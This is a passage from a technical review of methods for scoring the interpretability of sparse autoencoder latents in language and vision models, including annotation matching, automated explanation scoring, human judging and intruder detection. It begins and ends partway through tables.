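| TopK | rises to 2,048, falls at 4,096 | rises to 2,048 | levels off at about 512 to 1,024 |
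| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | rises to 4,096 | levels off at about 2,048 |

Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents, which suggests that SAEs often spread a concept over several latents. Choosing the latents one after another, as FBMP does, also improved the match. For the Matryoshka SAE on COCO, FBMP gave a corrected score of 0.34 with 256 latents and 0.40 with 2,048, while taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave 0.08 and 0.16.

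Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO having fewer concepts, which differ more from one another. COCO concepts such as "car" and "giraffe" are easier to tell apart than CUB concepts such as "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

The early peaks on CUB have at least two possible causes. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed unseen bird images less well as they grew, which the team reads as a sign of overfitting. A larger dictionary may also score worse because its latents are narrower than the annotations, even if they are no less meaningful. An average bird photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so an average attribute is present in about 10 percent of photographs. With 32 of 4,096 latents active per photograph, the average latent fires on only 0.8 percent. Even if all of those photographs showed the attribute, the latent's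 F1 score could not exceed 0.14, and three such latents with no overlap would reach 0.37. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs peaked later and latents differ widely in how often they fire.

To estimate how much an SAE could achieve, the team used the human labels to train a logistic regression probe for each attribute on the original vectors. On CUB with CLIP, every SAE scored well below the probes. CLIP's vectors therefore contain attribute information that neither single latents nor groups of three recover. The comparison is demanding because SAEs are trained without labels and a probe can combine all the dimensions of the vector.

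### How strongly a latent fires on each concept

F1 treats all activations above the threshold alike. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare their strengths instead. For one latent and k annotated concepts, they estimate how its activations are distributed on the inputs of each concept. They then measure how far apart the distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

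distance = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The distance is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The separability score is the average distance over all the latents, or over all the neurons of the original model.

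Suppose a latent fires strongly on 80 percent of business stories and weakly on the rest, and the shares are reversed for sports stories. The average of the two distributions is half strong and half weak, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The distance is the square root of the difference, √0.28, or 0.53.

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs, using five sets of annotated text:

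| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopaedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, about 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, about 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

In a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1, the SAE also scored higher than the original neurons on all five sets. Among SAEs of the same size, the sparser ones scored higher.

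Some of this increase may come from sparsity alone. The score assigns a distance of 1 to any latent whose activations all come from a single concept. If a latent fires on just two stories, chosen at random from two equally common topics, both will share a topic half the time, and the latent then gets a perfect score. Larger and sparser SAEs tend to have more latents that rarely fire. The study compares trained SAEs with the original neurons but not with untrained SAEs, which would show how much of the increase is due to sparsity.

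Some evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. Fereidouni and colleagues partly suppressed the activations associated with one concept to try to remove it from a model's predictions while preserving the others. This worked more selectively where separability was higher, with a correlation of 0.77. However, the data points include both SAEs and original neurons, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the two.

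The two teams also disagree about what a good latent is. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a latent may count as monosemantic even if it responds to several concepts, provided it does so at clearly different strengths. Klotz and colleagues think such a latent has not separated the concepts, and they discard activation strength partly to penalise it. A latent that fires at 5 on cats and at 20 on dogs would have a high separability score, but the label "dog" would be wrong whenever the latent fired on a cat. The label would need to include a range of strengths, such as "dog, above 15". The stricter view of Klotz and colleagues is more appropriate for testing a one-word label.

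### Concepts that nobody annotated

Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a unit for a concept missing from their dataset would score badly however clear the concept was. The same applies to F1, FBMP and the separability score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) names the need for external labels as a primary limitation of the separability score. CLIP's "smile" latent would have no correct match in CUB, which describes birds, or in COCO, which lists objects. A latent for Arabic script would not help predict the topics of English news stories. A low score can therefore mean that the annotations are unsuitable.

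Existing annotations also contain errors, and some depend on distinctions that a latent may not capture. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images with the highest activations for each of several matched attributes. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds lacked the label because their orange feathers were on the underside. The latents had apparently learned the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", the images fitted the concept but one was clearly mislabelled, so the score counted a correct activation as an error. For "purple underparts", none of the four images showed the attribute. It is very rare in CUB, so the SAE may have had too few examples to learn it.

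A latent can also match a concept's annotations well because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. The top four images for the latent matched to "sports ball" in COCO were all tennis scenes, but only two clearly showed a ball. Tennis and tennis balls appear together so often that the annotations can hardly separate them, so Klotz and colleagues also test latents on edited images that differ in one attribute.

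The matching score is based on the latents found for each annotated concept, so latents that match no concept do not lower it. With three latents per concept, the 312 attributes of CUB can involve at most 936 latents, and the 80 objects of COCO at most 240. In a dictionary of 4,096, this leaves at least 77 percent of the latents unmatched on CUB and 94 percent on COCO. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of these represent backgrounds or low-level visual properties, but their annotations cannot confirm this.

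## Generating descriptions automatically and testing their predictions

A language model can write a description of a latent in its own words from the inputs that activate it. It can therefore produce descriptions such as "words that begin with h" for CLIP's latent 17006. Human annotations and a fixed vocabulary would have missed this description because they cover only the concepts somebody thought to annotate or the words on a list. A second model is given the description, but not the activations, and predicts how the latent behaves on new inputs. The automated interpretability score measures how well those predictions match the latent's actual behavior.

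### Simulating a latent

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to SAE latents in four steps:

1. Record the latent's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
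2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show GPT-4 five of them, with the value for each token. GPT-4 writes a description of when the latent fires.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts the latent's value on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

If aₜ is the actual value on token t, pₜ the predicted value, and ā and p̄ their averages, the score is

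r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²].

Suppose the actual activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2. A prediction of 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97, although it misses the weak activation. Moving the predicted peak to the third token lowers the score to −0.44. The score therefore depends mostly on finding the strongest activations.

Half of the test fragments come from the top of the ranking because most units rarely fire. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, give this rarity as the main difficulty with testing on random texts alone. The drawback of this sampling is that weak activations have little influence on the result.

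According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the descriptions for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly on this test. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also points out that the score reflects only a correlation between the text and the neuron's activity. A neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

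### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that an SAE latent is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all.

In detection, the scoring model receives the description and five texts at a time, and predicts which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scoring model predicts whether all the marked tokens fit the description. With 100 texts per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 for 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680. Simulation costs $3,600 if the model predicts all the tokens at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one by one.

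As an example of detection, suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The test uses 50 texts that activate the latent, 35 with "don't stop" and 15 with "won't stop". It also uses 50 random texts that do not activate it, one of which contains "stop". The table gives the results for three descriptions, assuming the scoring model applies each one perfectly. The last two columns show the results of repeating the test with 50 harder negatives, texts in which "stop" follows some other word.

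| Description | Activating texts accepted | Random texts accepted | Accuracy | Harder negatives accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 50 | 1 | 99% | 50 | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 35 | 0 | 85% | 0 | 85% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The overly broad description "stop" scores almost perfectly with random negatives, easily beating the overly narrow description, but does no better than chance with harder negatives. Random texts are easy to reject because they are seldom related to the latent, so they inflate the score of any description that is roughly on the right topic.

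The even split between activating and other texts also hides how often a broad description is wrong on ordinary text. Most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues studied fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data. Suppose the imaginary latent fires on one text in 1,000, and 2 percent of the other texts contain "stop". The description "stop" would then be wrong for about 19 of every 20 texts that contain the word, despite its 99 percent accuracy in the test.

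Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest using latents with similar decoder directions to find harder negatives. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, adds in a blog post that this weakness matters more as SAEs grow, because their latents become more specific.

### Where the tests disagree

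Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 descriptions. Simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on which tokens activate the latent, while detection depends on which texts activate it.

One latent, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description picks out the right kind of word but is too vague about the texts in which such words activate the latent. Another, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also requires predicting which part of the address activates the latent.

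People also rated how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with scores on fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. All three scores therefore match human judgement to some extent, and a description that does well on both detection and fuzzing is more trustworthy than one that does well on only one of them.

### The models that write and score

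A latent can score low because a weak model wrote its description, which makes the latent look less interpretable than it is. In the same study, the median detection score was 0.70 for descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 for those by the 70B version and 0.75 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Descriptions written by people scored 0.74, and random descriptions 0.51. The gains from using a stronger model therefore level off at about the human score.

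The scoring model similarly affects the scores. Replacing Llama 70B with the 8B version as the scorer lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Scores from stronger models agree more closely. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, scored latents with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method.

### The strength of the activations

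Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while descriptions based on the full range of activations can be too broad. For one latent, the description based on the top examples was about buffers that separate or protect things. The description based on examples of all strengths also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74.

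For another latent, the description generated from the top examples was "descriptions of food or events where food is involved", and it scored 0.89. The description generated from the mixed examples was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54.

The buffer case also shows that a high score does not establish that a latent represents one concept. A description that lists several unrelated things will predict a polysemantic latent well if the list is accurate, so someone has to read the description to check whether it names a single concept.

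Test results also depend on how strongly the texts activate the latent. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell on weakly activating texts, and it fell fastest for descriptions based on the most strongly activating examples. A test that used only those top examples would miss this. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used top examples to write its descriptions and a wider range to test them. On average, 85 percent of the scoring model's positive predictions were correct, but it identified only 64 percent of the items that activated the latent.

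### Repeating the test on the same latents

Scores for individual latents also change when researchers repeat the test with different texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one choice at a time. They report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means a latent's score on one run is almost useless for predicting its score on the next. In each cell, the first figure is for SAE latents from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the second is for those from the larger Apertus-8B.

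| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Averages over many latents were much steadier. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four different text collections. But the ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A single run may therefore be enough to describe an SAE as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one latent and its label.

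The samples in this study were probably smaller than usual. Each collection had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. About half of the Apertus latents had fewer than ten activating texts. Larger samples should make scores more stable, but van der Ben and colleagues did not test by how much.

Even average scores are a poor basis for comparing SAE designs across studies. On Pythia, the choice of design accounted for less than 7 percent of the variation in simulation scores, while the random sample accounted for 59 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automated interpretability often fails to distinguish between designs, which is one reason their benchmark combines several measures.

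### Scoring well without the description

The way researchers assemble a test can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. The software marks a fixed number of tokens in texts that do not activate a latent, usually more than it marks in activating texts (3.6 versus 1.9 on average). A rule that only compares the number of marks with that fixed number reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 GPT-2 latents, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

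The models do not seem to have relied on this clue. Only one of the original models was still available, and its score changed by 0.001 when Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks. Chen also found no proof that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

A better baseline is to shuffle the descriptions so that each latent is paired with another latent's description. Jev, a commercial model, predicted the activations of 49 latents on ordinary text cut at random points. Its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations when it used the right descriptions, and 0.01 when it used shuffled ones. This gap is evidence that the descriptions carry information about the latents.

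### High scores for undependable latents

A latent's score can be too high or too low. Tian and colleagues found eight latents that scored above 0.9 but fired on none of the new texts that resembled their examples, though for three of them this may be an artefact of how the new texts began. They also looked at eight latents chosen at random from those that scored 0.6 or less but usually fired when they should, and most of these seemed interpretable.

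Some latents score poorly because they are easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6.

### A version for images

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adapted simulation to the neurons of vision models by using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict their activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stay closer to the language version by turning images into text:

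1. Train an SAE on the vectors that a vision model computes for small patches of each image.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and average the latent's activations within each of the 16 squares. LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, writes a caption for each square.
3. Find the ten images on which the latent has the highest average activation. Show a Gemma language model the captions and activations for five of them, on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence description.
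4. Give the same model the description and the captions for ten more images, namely the other five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation for all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Gemma described latent 4762 of an SAE trained on bird photographs as responding mainly to green vegetation, especially leaves, grass and plants. This description scored 0.76. But one of the squares given to Gemma showed blue sky and clouds, and the latent's activation on it was 6, as high as on a square with a leaf and higher than on one with grass.

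Chiaburu and colleagues print 11 of the 160 predictions for this latent, and these suggest how it could still score well. The actual activations are 4 or 5 for the first six squares and 1 or 2 for the last five, presumably because the first six come from a top image and the others from a random one. Gemma's predictions correlate at 0.94 with the actual values. Predicting one value for the first six squares and a lower one for the last five would give 0.97. A description can therefore score well because it fits the top images as a whole, even if the latent does not single out the vegetation in them.

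Chen found the same effect in OpenAI's data on 400 neurons. Predicting token activations from only the average activation of each text gave a mean correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions.

### Scores from 0.02 to 0.43

The team trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, ViT) and three image collections. One of the designs, matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained. In each SAE, the team scored the 200 latents with the highest average activation among those that fired often enough.

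| SAE design | Latents active per patch | Variance reconstructed | Mean score, lowest to highest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Chiaburu and colleagues randomly shuffled the captions for one of the ReLU SAEs as a control, and the mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. Gemma's predictions therefore depended on what the captions described and not on a clue such as the order of the images.

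Low scores are harder to interpret, because the problem may be in the captions, the description, the predictions or the latent. LLaVA was instructed to describe the textures, shapes and colours in a close-up, and the resulting descriptions mostly used generic terms. CLIP's "trio" latent would probably score low, since a caption for one-sixteenth of a photograph will rarely reveal that the whole photograph shows three people.

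The decoder directions of the ReLU SAEs may have barely moved from their random starting values, although Chiaburu and colleagues do not discuss this. The highest cosine similarity between any two of an SAE's decoder directions is 0.3146 for all three image collections with DINOv2, and 0.2111 for all three with each of the other vision models. Training on different data should not produce the same maximum to four decimal places, and random directions would give about 0.3 and 0.2. If the directions did barely move, an SAE can reach a mean score of 0.35 without learning a dictionary, which would fit the high scores that Korznikov and colleagues found for partly random SAEs.

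### A survey on two latents

To check whether the scores agree with human judgement, the team gave people the same task. Participants saw five images that strongly activated a latent, with each square marked low, medium or high, and described what the latent responded to. They then predicted the levels for ten more images. They did this for two latents from one SAE, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water.

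The team kept the 16 of 21 participants who gave a specific description for at least one latent. They also excluded 6 of the 20 test images because the latent's activation was zero in every square, so they couldn't calculate a correlation. For each of the other 14 images, they calculated how well Gemma's predictions and people's predictions each matched the actual activations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

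That interval allows for anything from almost no relationship to a very close one, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 14 images were independent, when they belong to only two latents. Gemma and the participants both did better on water (0.88 and 0.63) than on branches (0.66 and 0.51), so the difference between the two latents could account for part of the correlation.

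The survey tests whether the images that are hard for Gemma are also hard for people. Users of the score need to compare latents, and the survey cannot show whether people find high-scoring latents clearer than low-scoring ones. That would require many latents with a wide range of scores, but the survey used only two, both among the most active, and Gemma scored well on both. The result is encouraging for clear visual concepts like these two, but it does not validate the scores of the other latents.

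### Measures that do not agree

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the automated score with six other measures across the 27 SAEs:

- the share of latents that are active
- the quality of the reconstruction
- how far decoder directions lie from the nearest real image vector
- the highest cosine similarity between two decoder directions
- the share of pairs of latents that fire together on at least one image
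- the monosemanticity score, which is based on how similar a latent's activating images are to one another

Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. These were the pairs formed by three measures, the share of active latents and the two measures of decoder directions. Two of the three correlations had the opposite sign from what was expected. For example, sparser SAEs tended to have near-duplicate decoder directions, although under the usual theory of SAEs, sparse activity should go with well-separated directions. The automated score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

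Reconstruction quality was a particularly poor predictor of the automated score. The SAE with the worst reconstruction explained 89 percent of the variance but had the second-highest automated score, 0.42. The SAE with the lowest automated score, 0.02, explained 95 percent.

Some of these correlations may be missing because of how the comparison was set up. In 23 of the 27 SAEs, every pair of latents fired together at least once, so the measure of latents firing together barely varied between SAEs. Each design also appeared at only one level of sparsity, so the effects of design and sparsity are hard to separate. And because the comparison used averages over whole SAEs, two measures could still agree on which latents within an SAE are clearest.

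Even so, which SAE looks best depends on the measure, so a study that reports only one measure could reach a different conclusion by choosing another. A ReLU SAE trained on SigLIP had the best reconstruction, a ReLU SAE trained on ViT had the highest monosemanticity score, and a matching pursuit SAE trained on DINOv2 had the highest automated score.

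## Human judges and tests that need no label

When automatic measures disagree, researchers usually prefer the one closest to human judgement. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and trust a language model's ratings only as far as they correlate with human ones. But human judgement is also a measurement, and its reliability depends on what people see and what they must decide.

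### What inspection is for

Researchers use human inspection to reject bad labels, set thresholds and check automatic scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked the top words for each CLIP latent by hand to reject bad labels, and they based their 0.42 threshold partly on another hand check.

They don't report how well the raters agreed, so we can't tell how much the threshold depends on who did the checking. A threshold of 0.39 would have accepted the label "6". The procedure is also partly circular. If people choose a threshold because the labels above it look right, those labels will look right when the same people inspect them again. A fairer check would set the threshold on one sample of latents and inspect another.

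*C²R* includes an example of the third use. Three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's work on 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B, and each made 450 predictions about whether a latent was active. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. With an average of 15 predictions per latent, a single disagreement moves a score by almost 7 percentage points, which is enough to reorder latents with similar scores. The correlation is therefore more useful than the match rate for judging which of two latents is clearer.

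### Whether raters agree

In the simplest protocol, the researchers running a study read a latent's examples and write down what they see. Bricken and colleagues used a stricter protocol in 2023, in which a rater scored latents and neurons against a rubric without knowing which were which. This kept the rater from favouring the SAE, but with only one rater, we can't tell whether someone else would have given the same scores.

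In *From Input to Output* (2026), two raters with experience in SAE research judged how plausible a system's descriptions of 40 latents were, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. When a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, the raters agreed on 92.5 percent of the latents.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

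κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the pass verdicts, κ was 0.826, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement. The raters also gave each latent a "relation" label and agreed on only 70 percent of these, with a κ of 0.576, so people can agree that a description is plausible and still disagree about the details.

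Agreement can be far worse. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated explanations of two kinds of neural network other than SAEs on seven qualities, such as faithfulness and usefulness. For the first network, pairs of evaluators gave the same rating 32.1 percent of the time, and the version of kappa for several raters averaged −0.02. The paper attributes this to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently, and notes that 78.4 percent of ratings were within one point of each other.

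That last figure is weak evidence of agreement. Two people who picked at random from three neighbouring scores would give the same score 33 percent of the time and come within one point of each other 78 percent of the time, almost the same rates as the evaluators. The explanations may also have differed too little in quality for anyone to rank them. In either case, the ratings are very weak evidence of which explanation was better, and an average over the nine evaluators would hide the problem.

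### Predicting which image activates a unit

Ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. In forced-choice experiments, people predict something the researchers already know, so their answers can be checked. The two main studies predate the SAEs trained on CLIP and test units of ordinary vision models, but the design works for any unit.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units in GoogLeNet, a mid-2010s image classifier. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One photograph came from the top of the activation ranking and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

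The study compared photographs with synthetic reference images, which a computer generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Reference images | Participants | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 23 | 73% | 64% |

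Participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the references supplied nearly all the information. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images, which supports the usual practice of inspecting real inputs. Accuracy was 18 points lower with a single photograph than with the full set.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They chose 767 units at random from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers. Each worker had to pass practice trials, and the researchers mixed five obvious questions in with the 40 real ones to catch inattentive workers. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

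With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for every model, and the newest models did no better than GoogLeNet. There was also no meaningful relation between how few images a unit fires on and how easy it is to understand, which is a reason not to treat sparsity itself as a sign of clarity.

Accuracy fell sharply when the task became slightly harder. For two of the models, the team kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the ranking, starting with the 99th percentile. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not always clear in the harder one. A person can therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly and still have little idea how it responds to the rest.

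The task also fails to detect polysemantic units. If a unit responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, the reference images will show both, and a participant only has to choose a car over an empty field. A high score means that people can predict the unit's response in easy cases, even if the unit has more than one meaning.

Cost also limits human testing. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing the smallest SAE for CLIP ViT-L/14, with 6,144 latents, would cost about $22,000. Each unit would get around 30 answers, so at 80 percent accuracy the standard error would be 7 percentage points, too large to separate a latent at 75 percent from one at 85 percent.

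### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose apply the same idea to SAEs trained on language models. They call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish the texts that activate it from those that do not, even without being able to describe the difference. In tests based on descriptions, a low score can mean either that the latent has no pattern or that the description missed it. Without a description, a low score can only mean that the latent has no pattern.

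Their main test, intruder detection, works like this:

1. Divide the latent's activating texts into ten groups by strength of activation, and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four texts from that group, each 32 tokens long.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one.
4. Mark the activating tokens in the four texts, and about as many random tokens in the intruder.
5. Ask a judge to pick out the intruder.

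The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten groups. Guessing gives 20 percent.

The latents came from four TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, trained on different layers of the small language model SmolLM2 135M. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves. They tested 105 latents, most of them with 10 to 20 sets of texts. Their accuracy averaged 64 percent and reached 78 percent on the strongest activations. It was above 80 percent for a third of the latents and below 30 percent for one in seven.

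Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. For three other language models, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.80. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.52, and that model found the intruder 27 percent of the time. People usually did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that Claude was not using patterns too convoluted for people to see.

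There is less evidence on agreement between people. On 40 latents, with three to five sets each, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated with one judge's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69. With so few sets per latent, luck would normally keep the correlation between two people below 0.87, so the judges probably saw the same sets. If so, part of their agreement reflects which sets were hard rather than which latents were clear. It would also be useful to know how people who did not help design the test would do.

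A high score does not establish that a latent has a single meaning. Imagine one that fires equally often on recipes and on tax law, and a judge who recognises both themes perfectly:

- In one set out of eight, all four texts share a theme, and the intruder stands out.
- In three sets out of eight, the texts split two and two. The intruder is the only one without a partner, so it stands out again.
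- In the other half of the sets, the texts split three to one, and the judge has to guess between two odd ones.

The judge would be right 75 percent of the time, above the human average of 64 percent. Someone would still have to read the examples to notice the two themes.

Intruder detection cannot show which of two competing labels, such as "beer" and "alcoholic", is better, because the intruders are mostly unrelated to the latent. Detection with random negatives has the same limitation. Intruder detection is therefore most useful before labelling, to establish that there is a pattern to label.

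### Strong and weak examples of the same latent

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different strength group. If a latent registered only whether a single concept was present, strong and weak examples would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20 percent.

Paulo and Belrose ran this version on 3,700 latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Llama picked out the text with the weakest activation from among those with the strongest 51 percent of the time, which rules out the idea that most latents are both monosemantic and purely on-or-off. When a text with the strongest activation was placed among those with the weakest, Llama picked it out only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

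If latents measured the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, a strong example among weak ones should be about as easy to find as a weak example among strong ones. The difference may arise because strong examples share a clear theme and weak ones do not. A weak text would then look out of place among strong ones, but a strong text among varied weak ones might look like the most typical of the five.

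Weak activations still carry some information. In the ordinary intruder test, accuracy on the weakest activations was well above chance, and above 75 percent for the clearest latents.

### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Intruder detection still needs a person or a capable language model. The second test, example embedding scoring, uses a much smaller model that turns each text into a vector. For a new text q that activates the latent, it calculates

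Δ₊ = (average cosine between q and other activating texts) − (average cosine between q and non-activating texts).

Suppose an activating text has cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with two other activating texts, and 0.3 and 0.1 with two non-activating texts. Then Δ₊ is the difference between the two averages, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Similarly, Δ₋ measures how much closer a non-activating text is to other non-activating texts than to activating ones. Paulo and Belrose combine the results over many texts into an AUC.

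Ordinary embedding models did badly, perhaps because they could not interpret the marks around the activating tokens. The scores from one such model had a correlation of 0.42 with human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose then trained a model of about 400 million parameters on examples from roughly 300 latents of another network. The correlation rose to 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.75 for a language model doing intruder detection. (The paper's conclusion still describes embedding scores as the less accurate of the two. That was true in 2025, when Paulo and Belrose's first version used an untrained embedding model.)

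The trained model still depends partly on descriptions. All the latents it learned from were easy to describe, with descriptions that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Its scores also correlate more closely with fuzzing scores (0.87) than with human judgement.

The same comparison helps in choosing between the description-based tests. Human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, probably because fuzzing and the intruder test both mark individual tokens and detection does not.

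### The monosemanticity score

For images, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar a latent's activating images are to one another. They rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, supplies a vector for each image. The score is then

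MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations on two images, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the images' vectors, and both sums run over every pair of different images. Pairs that activate the latent strongly count most, and a pair drops out if either activation is 0.

For example, a latent could have activations of 1 and 0.8 on two portraits of smiling people, 0.2 on a car, and 0 on every other image. The portraits could have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car.

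| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two portraits | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
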